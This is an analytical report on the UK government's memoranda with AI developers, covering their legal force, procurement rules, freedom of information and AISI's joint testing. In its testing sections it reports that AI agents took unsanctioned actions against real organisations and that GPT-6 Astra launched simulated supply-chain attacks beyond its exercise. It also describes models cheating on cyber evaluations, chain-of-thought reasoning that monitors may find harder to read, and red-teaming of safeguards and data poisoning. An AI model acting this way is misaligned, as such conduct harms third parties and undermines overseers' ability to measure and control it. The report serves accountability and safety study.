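Courts can sometimes hold public bodies to promises that are not contracts. If an authority clearly promises to act in a certain way, a person affected may have a "legitimate expectation", which courts can protect through judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. Google or a member of the public could try to use this doctrine against DSIT, but DSIT could not use it against Google because it does not apply to a company's ordinary commercial decisions.

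The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019) shows how hard it is to enforce a government promise in court. Loyalist gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989, and members of the security forces had colluded with the killers. In 2004 the Northern Ireland secretary told his widow, Geraldine, and the Commons that there would be a public inquiry. A later government decided on a review with fewer powers. The court agreed that ministers had made an unequivocal promise and that Mrs Finucane had a legitimate expectation, but her claim to the inquiry failed because the court found no evidence that they had broken the promise in bad faith or without genuine policy grounds. She did win a declaration, on human rights grounds, that the state had still not held an adequate investigation.

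A company relying on a memorandum would start from a much weaker promise. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) discusses a narrow version of the doctrine, which requires the promise to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and a defined person or group to have given something in return or relied on it to their detriment. The legal scholar Joanna Bell objects that not everyone who receives an official promise has the means to rely on it in that way. That objection would matter more to a citizen than to Google, which could easily show that it had spent money. Google would have more difficulty showing that the promise was unqualified, because DSIT described the whole arrangement as voluntary and not legally binding.

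Even a clear promise may not bind the government. In a 2019 case summarised by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Turkish businesspeople challenged a change in Home Office policy. The judge found that the earlier guidance was clear and that relying on it was reasonable, but he let the change stand because it served legitimate public aims and was proportionate.

The memoranda give citizens little basis for a legal claim. In DSIT's agreement with Anthropic, the government undertakes to prioritise privacy and public needs when it develops AI services. Someone who thought a service had mishandled their information would do better to rely on data protection law, which creates specific rights. The promise to give British scientists priority access to DeepMind's tools came from Google, so the scientists could not enforce it through a claim against the government.

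### Buying from a company that has signed

The *Procurement Act 2023* requires a department to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. Its main provisions took effect on 24 February 2025, eleven days after Kyle and Amodei signed the first memorandum. Lexis+'s *Preliminary market engagement under the Procurement Act 2023* explains that the new rules cover procurements launched on or after that date, while those already under way remain subject to the old rules. Which rules apply therefore depends on when the department starts the procurement, whatever the date of the memorandum.

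Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, officials may talk to companies before inviting bids to work out what they need, who could supply it and on what terms. This is called "preliminary market engagement". Officials must make sure that the companies they talk to do not gain an unfair advantage, and the department must exclude from the competition any company whose unfair advantage it cannot remove. Officials must also publish a notice of the contact or explain in the tender notice why they did not.

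Work under a memorandum can fall within these rules even if nobody involved thinks of it as part of a purchase. Under the government's *Guidance on Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024), this depends on the purpose and subject of the contact, not its formality. If a DeepMind engineer helped officials decide what a government chatbot should do, and the officials then invited bids to build one, those conversations would probably count. AISI's research on dangerous capabilities probably does not, because AISI is not doing it to prepare a purchase. The guidance advises officials to record the information exchanged, which they can then share with other bidders.

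This helps explain why the memoranda disclaim any effect on future purchases. Google has an interest in stating that taking part gives it no advantage, because an unfair advantage could get it excluded. DSIT has an interest too, because a losing supplier can sue over a breach of the Act. But the disclaimer would carry little weight in such a lawsuit if the evidence showed that Google's engineers had learned something useful that officials never passed on to its rivals.

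The rules on conflicts of interest concern ministers and people acting for the department. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, an interest can be personal, professional or financial, and anyone who influences a purchasing decision counts as acting in relation to it. A company's engineer who advised a department closely enough might therefore come within the rules. Officials must prepare a conflicts assessment before inviting bids. Official guidance, Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, extends their duties to conflicts that a reasonable person might wrongly believe to exist. But the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that officials only have to publish confirmation that they prepared the assessment. Outsiders may therefore never learn how a department dealt with a bidder's memorandum.

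In September 2026, critics raised concerns about a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and chairs a government-backed innovation agency, because he had taken a prominent role at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he would recuse himself from matters involving the company and that the agency's executive makes the procurement decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Recusal works well for a decision about Anthropic by name, but it is harder to apply to a general decision, such as which kinds of AI research to fund, that could help or hurt the company indirectly.

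Critics of the memoranda worry more about influence that these rules don't cover than about breaches of them. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that if governments come to depend on OpenAI's tools, they may favour the company in policy decisions. A signatory also gets to know officials and their problems before any competition starts. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. It said the project "builds on" the memorandum and called the assistant one of the first major outcomes of the work that followed. The duties on early contact do not apply to contracts below the Act's financial thresholds, so a company could become established through a small pilot before officials had to consider its rivals on equal terms.

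The UK government's reply is that the memorandum does not prejudice future procurement, a disclaimer it repeated in the notes to its announcement of the OpenAI agreement. Engadget points out that Britain remains free to take a better offer from Anthropic. OpenAI's models were also already running in Humphrey, the civil service's set of AI tools, before OpenAI signed, so the memorandum cannot explain that business. However, Anthropic's account suggests that signing a memorandum can put a company in a good position to win work, though it does not show that DSIT broke any rule.

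### What officials can keep secret

Anyone can ask a department for recorded information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. The Act does not cover companies, so a request has to go to whichever part of government holds the papers. Since DSIT ended, that could be any of several departments. Six of the Act's exemptions are most likely to apply to papers about the memoranda.

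| Exemption | What it protects | Likely example | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | Advice from GCHQ on a model's hacking ability | No |
| Section 24 | National security | AISI's detailed results on biological weapons | Yes |
| Section 35 | Policy still in development, ministers' communications | Papers on whether to regulate AI developers | Yes |
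| Section 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Candid emails about a company's reliability | Yes |
| Section 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Technical details of an unreleased model | No, but see below |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Prices, product plans | Yes |

Where there is a public interest test, officials must disclose the information unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for openness. Section 41 has no such test, but it applies only if the company could successfully sue for breach of confidence, and a strong public interest in disclosure can defeat such a claim.

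Section 41 also covers only information that a public authority has "obtained" from someone else. In 2006 the Information Tribunal held that negotiated terms in Derry City Council's agreement with the airline Ryanair did not count as information obtained from the airline. By the same reasoning, officials could probably use section 41 to withhold the model details that DeepMind gives AISI, but not the wording of the research memorandum between them. To withhold the wording, they would need another exemption, most likely one with a public interest test. A requester whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, though this can take many months.

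### If Google stopped giving access

If Google stopped giving AISI priority access to its frontier models in month ten of the 36 months, the law would be the same whether DSIT or the Cabinet Office handled it. The Cabinet Office would have had to do so, because month ten would have fallen in September and October 2026, after the government broke up DSIT. This example is hypothetical, though a real dispute over British access to new American models arose in 2026.

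DSIT would first have to show that Google had departed from the text. That would be easy if AISI lost all access. If AISI got each model a week before release instead of a month, Google could reply that a week was still "priority". If AISI could use only the public version, Google might say that AISI still had "technical access", though that would be a poor reading of the clause.

Even if Google clearly departed from the memorandum, a claim for breach of contract would fail. Under *Rose and Frank*, a court would respect the disclaimer, so DSIT could get neither damages nor an order restoring access. The 36-month term would not help, because DSIT's text describes it as how long the memorandum "will remain active" and does not promise a continued supply of models. Google would not need an exit clause to leave a memorandum that never bound it. DSIT could not rely on *Cohen* either, because the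 investors in that case relied on a memorandum that described itself as binding. A claim for misrepresentation would require evidence that Google never meant to provide access when it signed, and nine months of providing it would suggest otherwise.

Judicial review would be no use against Google because it is a private company. The memorandum also does not give AISI any power to demand a model, and AISI had no such power when it was founded.

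DSIT could not lawfully retaliate by marking down Google's bids for unrelated contracts, because it must treat suppliers equally. The memorandum also provides that participation will not disadvantage the company. The Procurement Act lets departments exclude suppliers for some serious failures on earlier contracts, but a memorandum is not a contract. Officials also could not publish secrets DeepMind had already shared, since a duty of confidence can continue after cooperation ends.

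DSIT could still respond in several ways, though none would give AISI immediate access to the withheld model. Ministers could complain to Hassabis privately or to Parliament publicly. They could withdraw AISI researchers from joint projects and end the talks on Gemini for Government, because the memorandum obliges neither side to pursue a commercial deal. AISI could test the public version after release, although it would learn less and any warning would come later. A department buying AI models in future could make access for safety testing a condition of the contract, provided the condition was relevant to the purchase and applied to every bidder. Google would be bound by that condition if it won. DSIT could also offer Google a binding access agreement or ask Parliament to pass a law.

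### Why a company might comply anyway

Damage to reputation is the traditional penalty for breaking a promise of honour, but it only works if people find out. Since ministers will not say which models AISI can test, a company could reduce AISI's access without the public or rival developers noticing. Ministers would also have a motive to keep quiet, since they announced the partnership as a success. Concern for reputation therefore protects visible promises, such as Cisco's student placements, better than AISI's access.

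Repeated dealings probably do more to keep both sides cooperating. DeepMind releases new models regularly, and a company that denies AISI access to one can expect less help with the next, including with faults in its safeguards that it would rather fix before release. AISI has reason to be discreet and quick if it wants the company to keep working with it.

The hope of winning contracts gives a company another reason to stay on good terms with the government. Google has a commercial interest in selling Gemini to departments, and it might think that helping AISI will make officials more receptive. But procurement law does not allow ministers to offer contracts as a reward for access to models, so this incentive can only work as an unspoken hope. That same hope leads critics to suspect favouritism.

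Ministers can also threaten to bring in the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024, and a company might prefer voluntary testing to statutory powers like those some other governments have. But the threat weakens each year the government does not carry it out, especially while ministers are asking the same companies to invest in Britain.

### The binding papers alongside

The binding agreements the parties sign separately may matter more than the memoranda. A company that gives AISI an unreleased model would normally want a confidentiality agreement first, and perhaps terms on who may use the model and where. If Google handles personal data on a department's behalf, data protection law requires a binding contract between them. Supply contracts bind both sides on price, service and termination.

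| Document | Binding? | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT's memoranda | No | Yes, in full |
| AISI's research memorandum with DeepMind | Unclear from the announcements | Summary only |
| Confidentiality and model-access agreements | Normally | DSIT published none with the memoranda |
| Data-sharing agreements | Depends on the terms; a contract for processing personal data is | DSIT published none with the memoranda |
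| Supply contracts | Yes | Usually a notice; for most contracts above £5 million, also a copy with sensitive passages removed |

If a separate access agreement required Google to provide its models for a fixed period, officials could enforce it during that period despite the disclaimer in the memorandum.

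## Results of joint testing, research and information sharing

AISI's testing and research with the companies is the best-documented work described in the memoranda, because AISI and the developers publish some quantitative results. Most of these results concern Anthropic and OpenAI. The extent to which the memoranda caused this work is much harder to determine, because AISI was testing the leading companies' models before any of those companies signed.

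### How a test before release works

A developer gives AISI access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some stage of its development. AISI's researchers set it prepared tasks, often many times over, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. To find out what the model could do for someone who misused it, they test it "under deliberately permissive conditions" (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026), with access to the open internet and some of its safety filters off.

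How much else AISI can see depends on the company. OpenAI let it read the raw chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, not just the summaries users see. This access mattered because AISI wanted to know whether the model realised it was breaking the rules of an exercise, and the model's actions alone would not have shown that.

Testers often have little time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes AISI's testing time only as limited, and AISI could not finish some of its tests. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tested the same model, had three days and could read the chain of thought on two of them. Another week or two of testing would probably have improved the results more than any change to the wording of a memorandum.

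The company learns what AISI found and can act on it before release. OpenAI printed AISI's main findings in the Astra system card, with a list of their limitations, and AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. In 2024 the public had to wait longer for anything. OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the British and American institutes published their joint results on 18 December. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

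AISI also combines results from different developers. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government said it would use the report to inform policy and guide its work with developers.

### Mythos Preview and the simulated network attacks

AISI's best-known results are from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

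These exercises test one skill at a time. A real attacker has to combine many skills, moving from one machine to the next and using what they learn on the way. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Counting the steps a model completes measures partial progress, which a pass or fail result would not.

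Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which represents the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that little can be inferred from this failure about the model's ability to attack industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network.

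In May, AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Published | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
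| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed that network before. AISI found a noticeable gain between two versions with the same name, so a pre-release test of one checkpoint may understate the capabilities of later versions.

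The simulated networks are easier to attack than most important real ones. They have no security staff or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it a way into the network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may also understate what the model can do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

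AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to measure the speed of progress. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's test conditions. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

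The newest part of that curve is the least reliable. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. Figures from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, provide some outside support. AISI calculates from them that the time horizon for software engineering tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

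In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer can earn a score without having the skill the task was meant to measure.

Despite these problems, the state benefited from this access. AISI passes its findings to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that advises businesses on protecting their networks. The centre can then warn businesses before attackers have similar tools.

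### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next major published test examined whether a model would stay within its instructions, and it arose partly from an accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the AI agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI made the incident public itself, and in October it described changes to the security of its test systems and the work that remained.

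AISI built a test for Astra around the same sort of behaviour. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. AISI tested whether Astra would go outside the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). This time the model could not reach real systems, because other language models simulated the internet.

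Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI made the instructions more explicit, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the replies as automated.

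The main doubt about this result is whether Astra believed any of it was real. Its chain of thought often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is not much reassurance. AISI was still running experiments on this question when the system card came out.

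AISI also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research inside an imaginary AI company, and found none. It found that Astra could solve far harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol when neither wrote out its reasoning, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. Both abilities could make it harder for a person or program reading the chain of thought to notice bad behaviour. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and made no overall claim about that.

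OpenAI judged from its own broader set of tests that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to behave as its developers intended. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be true, since a model can improve overall and get worse in one respect. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have missed AISI's finding, which is a good argument for having an outside tester.

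The government has used the Astra test to defend its relations with the companies. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested Astra, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's published work since then includes an October study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools would be less useful.

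### Strengthening the companies' safeguards

The government learned about models from the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra. AISI's 2025 work on safeguards also changed the companies' products, so it shows more clearly what a developer gains by cooperating.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 to find weaknesses. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI repeatedly probed prototypes, which OpenAI strengthened before AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

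OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also turned off individual protections so that AISI could test each part separately, and did not ban AISI's accounts for behaving like an attacker's. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to fix its software or its policy enforcement, and others to retrain its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous material.

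Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both governments' institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic showed the testers the classifiers' scores in real time, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding, and gave them documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one discovery, because patching that single problem would have left related weaknesses open.

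Access to internal details helped AISI mainly by saving time. An outsider with only the finished product has to guess which of several protections stopped an attempt, while AISI could find out and concentrate on the weakest. Because of this access, AISI's successes are limited evidence of what real attackers could do. OpenAI noted that malicious users, without the same access and expertise, would have found some of the failures much harder to discover.

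OpenAI reported that, by the end of the intensive period in 2025, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger. Bypassing all of them with a method that worked across many requests now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, which in normal use would probably lead to a ban. Neither company gave failure rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

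Nearly all the detail comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that directs readers to the companies' accounts, but it confirms that the deep access was necessary for the work and that the collaboration was voluntary. The US government's NIST assigned credit slightly differently, describing the improvements as a result of CAISI's research, "completed in partnership with" AISI.

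Despite these improvements, in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could still get past the best-defended systems. By July it had turned to the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch their own models misbehaving. A safeguard that worked in August 2025 may not stop a better attacker or protect a more capable model a year later, which is an argument for continuous work rather than a single test before each release.

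### Joint research

Safeguards work deals with products about to go on sale. The research memorandum AISI and Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 was meant to extend their partnership beyond testing to more basic questions. Isaac and Larter set out a three-part agenda.

The first is monitoring chains of thought, which could let developers catch a model planning something harmful. This works only while the model needs to write out its reasoning and the written version matches its actual reasoning. AISI's findings on Astra nine months later suggest that the research is urgent, because the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the less there is to monitor.

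The second part covers what DeepMind calls socioaffective misalignment, in which a model harms users while following instructions. One example might be a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night. AISI's ordinary tests for hacking or biological knowledge would not detect this, because the harm can occur without any single answer being dangerous.

The third is the economy, where the researchers plan to simulate real-world work tasks and have experts score and check them. They will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how well they represent actual jobs, hoping to predict longer-term effects on the labour market. That prediction is likely to be the difficult part, because a model may perform well on every task in a job description and still not replace the person. Jobs also involve responsibility, relationships and deciding what to do next.

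The partners' best-known joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, came out before the memorandum and also involved researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. AISI has since published work on two of the three subjects. In February 2026 it released a pilot study, conducted with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how far AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. In May it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Both fit the agenda but may not have come from the DeepMind partnership, since AISI has its own reasons to study these subjects.

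Anthropic's clearest research collaboration with AISI since its memorandum was an October 2025 study, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study examined data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave later. The researchers concluded that such attacks, which are a risk for every developer, may be easier than experts had believed.

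Companies can also support AISI's research with money or staff. The largest relevant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers who work on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That figure is the combined total from a coalition, so it does not show how much any one signatory gave. The split matters because a large share from a company whose models AISI tests would at least make AISI look less independent.

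The staff time that companies contribute is easier to see. OpenAI's engineers built special versions of its systems for AISI and adjusted them in response to the results, and Anthropic's engineers held frequent technical meetings with the testers. This help may be worth more to AISI than a grant, because public money could not buy access to an unreleased safeguard or the people who designed it.

### Information sharing

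It is harder to check whether the three frontier companies have shared the other information mentioned in their memoranda, such as Anthropic's usage data and DeepMind's indicators of AI progress, because the public only learns of a briefing for officials if somebody mentions it.

The safeguards work is the best-documented case of companies giving the UK government information they do not give the public. OpenAI shared internal policies and Anthropic shared records of known weaknesses, which a rival or a criminal would like to have. But AISI needed this material for a particular task, and it does not amount to a regular flow of information about where the technology is going.

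AISI has its own indicator of whether progress is speeding up, the doubling time of its cyber tasks, which doesn't depend on information from DeepMind. But AISI can measure a model only once it has one to test, whereas a developer may know months earlier that its next model is unusually strong, or that AI has begun to do much of the developer's research. DeepMind's indicators would be most valuable if they gave AISI that earlier information.

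The government has gone beyond agreements with single companies in studying the economic effects of AI. In June 2026 it launched the AI Economics Institute, a research group inside government modelled on AISI, to study the effects on jobs and productivity. Nearly 40 companies signed an agreement to share what they had learned about AI's economic impact, according to the newsletter *London Tech Week 2026* (2026). The government also planned a working group with technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for the end of that month, and wanted the institute to use public-sector data.

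In principle, this arrangement is better than three separate promises. Anthropic's data can show what people ask Claude to do, but not whether the work was any good or whether an employer then hired fewer people. Companies that use AI know more about that, and official statistics can show whether their experience is typical. The weakness is that firms choose to take part, and those that are proud of their results may be more willing to share them than those that have just made large job cuts. The institute will therefore need to check what firms report against data that companies did not volunteer.

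### Before and after the memoranda

By November 2024, three months before the first memorandum, AISI was already naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. The tests of Mythos Preview and Astra therefore may not have resulted from the memoranda, even though each took place after the company concerned had signed one.

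| Company and date of DSIT memorandum | Work with AISI before | Work with AISI after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Test of upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024; early safeguards work | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1; data-poisoning study; tests of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Test of o1, December 2024; safeguards testing from May 2025 | Safeguards testing through the release of GPT-5; tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
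| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Model testing from November 2023; joint paper on chains of thought | Three-part research agenda |
| ElevenLabs, June 2026 | Research partnership from February 2026 | Studies named in the memorandum |

The work became deeper over time. The 2024 tests were separate exercises around particular releases, whereas the safeguards work lasted for months and involved far more internal information. But OpenAI's safeguards work began two months before Altman signed the memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have started it. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that its collaboration had developed "over the past year" from initial consultations, which means it also began some months before the company's memorandum.

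Both companies attribute the work to voluntary agreements with AISI and CAISI, and neither mentions its memorandum with DSIT. The American agreements could plausibly have led to the work on their own. NIST announced in 2024 that the US institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to collaborate closely with the British institute in giving both companies feedback on safety. British testers may have gained some of their access through that partnership.

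The collaboration would probably have deepened even if Kyle and Kendall had not signed the memoranda. AISI became a more useful partner as it built better tests and hired people who could find faults that the companies' own staff had missed. The models also became more dangerous, which gave developers more reason to want outside help.

One way to isolate the effect of a memorandum is to look at companies without one. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft, which has signed none of the nine DSIT memoranda. The partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities, work on safeguards and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, much like AISI's work with the signatories. AISI also tests open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 it found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed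 models released four to seven months earlier. AISI can run open models through the same simulated networks without any commitment from their developers, but only once the models are publicly released.

This kind of work does not require a memorandum with DSIT, and signing one does not guarantee access, as Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 showed.

The memorandum could still have helped AISI in ways outsiders would not see. An AISI researcher who wanted time from busy OpenAI engineers could point to Altman's signature on it, and a manager might find the request harder to refuse. Comparing dates cannot rule out that effect. Emails or minutes showing why a company extended AISI's access when it did would be much better evidence.

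The Google DeepMind partnership is the most likely to show an effect from a memorandum, because it was mainly about testing until December 2025, when the new agreement added a research programme on three named subjects. Any effect may still be due to AISI's separate research memorandum rather than DSIT's. The joint paper on chains of thought also shows that researchers on both sides were already working together on one of the three subjects without either memorandum.

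## Use in public services and science: contracts, trials and disclosures

The promises on public services should be easier to check than those on security research, because departments publish notices of most contracts and have to answer freedom of information requests. By late 2026 the Ministry of Justice had bought ChatGPT for some staff, and the GOV.UK app included a chatbot that civil servants had built on Claude. It is unclear whether either resulted from a memorandum. There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind's and Cohere's promises.

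### The Valliance request

Valliance, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, used a freedom of information request to ask DSIT what the OpenAI memorandum had achieved. It asked which problems ministers had chosen to tackle first, how many projects had got past the experimental stage and when the public could expect to benefit (Lagonsin, *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, 2026). DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*).

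This reply proves less than the headlines suggest. DSIT answered only for itself, and other departments can use OpenAI's products without telling it. The reply covered only "trials", which excludes early discussions and full purchases. It was also limited to trials "under the memorandum", but departments buy OpenAI's software through ordinary procurement, so DSIT could have bought ChatGPT for all its own staff and still given the same reply.

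It is still evidence of a slow start. The memorandum was supposed to help DSIT and OpenAI find uses for AI across government, and DSIT would probably have mentioned a promising trial if it had one. Neither UKTN nor Lagonsin reports any answer to the question of which problems the government had prioritised.

Valliance is a consultancy that sells AI projects, so it loses work when businesses hesitate over AI. Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, said that a lack of visible progress would cause such hesitation. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of his conclusions about the wider economy, but it does not change what DSIT wrote.

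The government gave MPs a more favourable account in the same month. On 18 March 2026, Narayan cited the Ministry of Justice as his example of work with OpenAI, saying that the company was collaborating with the ministry to "support businesses with AI innovation" (Parallel Parliament). That description does not clearly fit the ministry's deal, which gives civil servants a chatbot. He may have meant the option for British business customers to store data in the UK, which OpenAI launched alongside the deal. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) had also presented the deal as progress since the memorandum.

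### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

Under that deal, announced in October 2025, 2,500 of the ministry's employees were to get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI said staff in an earlier pilot had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but did not say how much. The ministry was also due to be the first customer to use the new British data storage. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* points out that American law may still let US authorities obtain data that an American company holds abroad.

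Computer Weekly calls the deal a memorandum of understanding in its own right, while OpenAI calls it an agreement. *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes the government's press release, which credited OpenAI's "ongoing partnership with the Ministry of Justice". That wording suggests that OpenAI has a direct relationship with the ministry, separate from DSIT's memorandum.

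OpenAI announced the ChatGPT agreement on 22 October 2025 without giving a price or term, but a contract notice from the Ministry of Justice (2025) may provide both. On 25 September 2025, the ministry awarded CDW, a software reseller, a contract for a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" worth up to £6,753,400 over two years from 1 October. The timing fits the ChatGPT agreement, but the notice does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT.

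This may not be the ChatGPT contract, or ChatGPT may account for only part of the sum. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer* uses the word "foundational" for a different product, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which is available to all ministry staff. If the money paid only for ChatGPT for 2,500 people, it would come to about £1,350 per person per year, which seems a lot for a chatbot. The contract may cover more people or other tools.

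If it is the ChatGPT contract, the pilot probably began before Altman and Kyle signed the memorandum. Bidding closed on 8 September, only seven weeks after they signed, and the ministry could hardly have run a pilot, assessed it and held a competition in that time.

By then, the government was already using OpenAI's models in the Humphrey tools and in Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had also used them in early versions of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about government services. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful in 2023.

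OpenAI's memorandum did not protect its GOV.UK Chat business. By October 2025, three months after the company signed, GDS was evaluating Claude for theAI tool instead, according to Baroness Lloyd's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). She said GDS chose models based on performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards. Microsoft had not signed any of DSIT's nine memoranda, but one of its AI products was available to every Ministry of Justice employee.

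### Anthropic and GOV.UK

Two GOV.UK projects use Anthropic's technology. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using published guidance, and GDS builds it with its own staff. Anthropic is also helping GDS build an assistant that is meant to guide people through a process, such as finding work, and remember their circumstances between visits. Anthropic describes only the assistant as an outcome of its memorandum.

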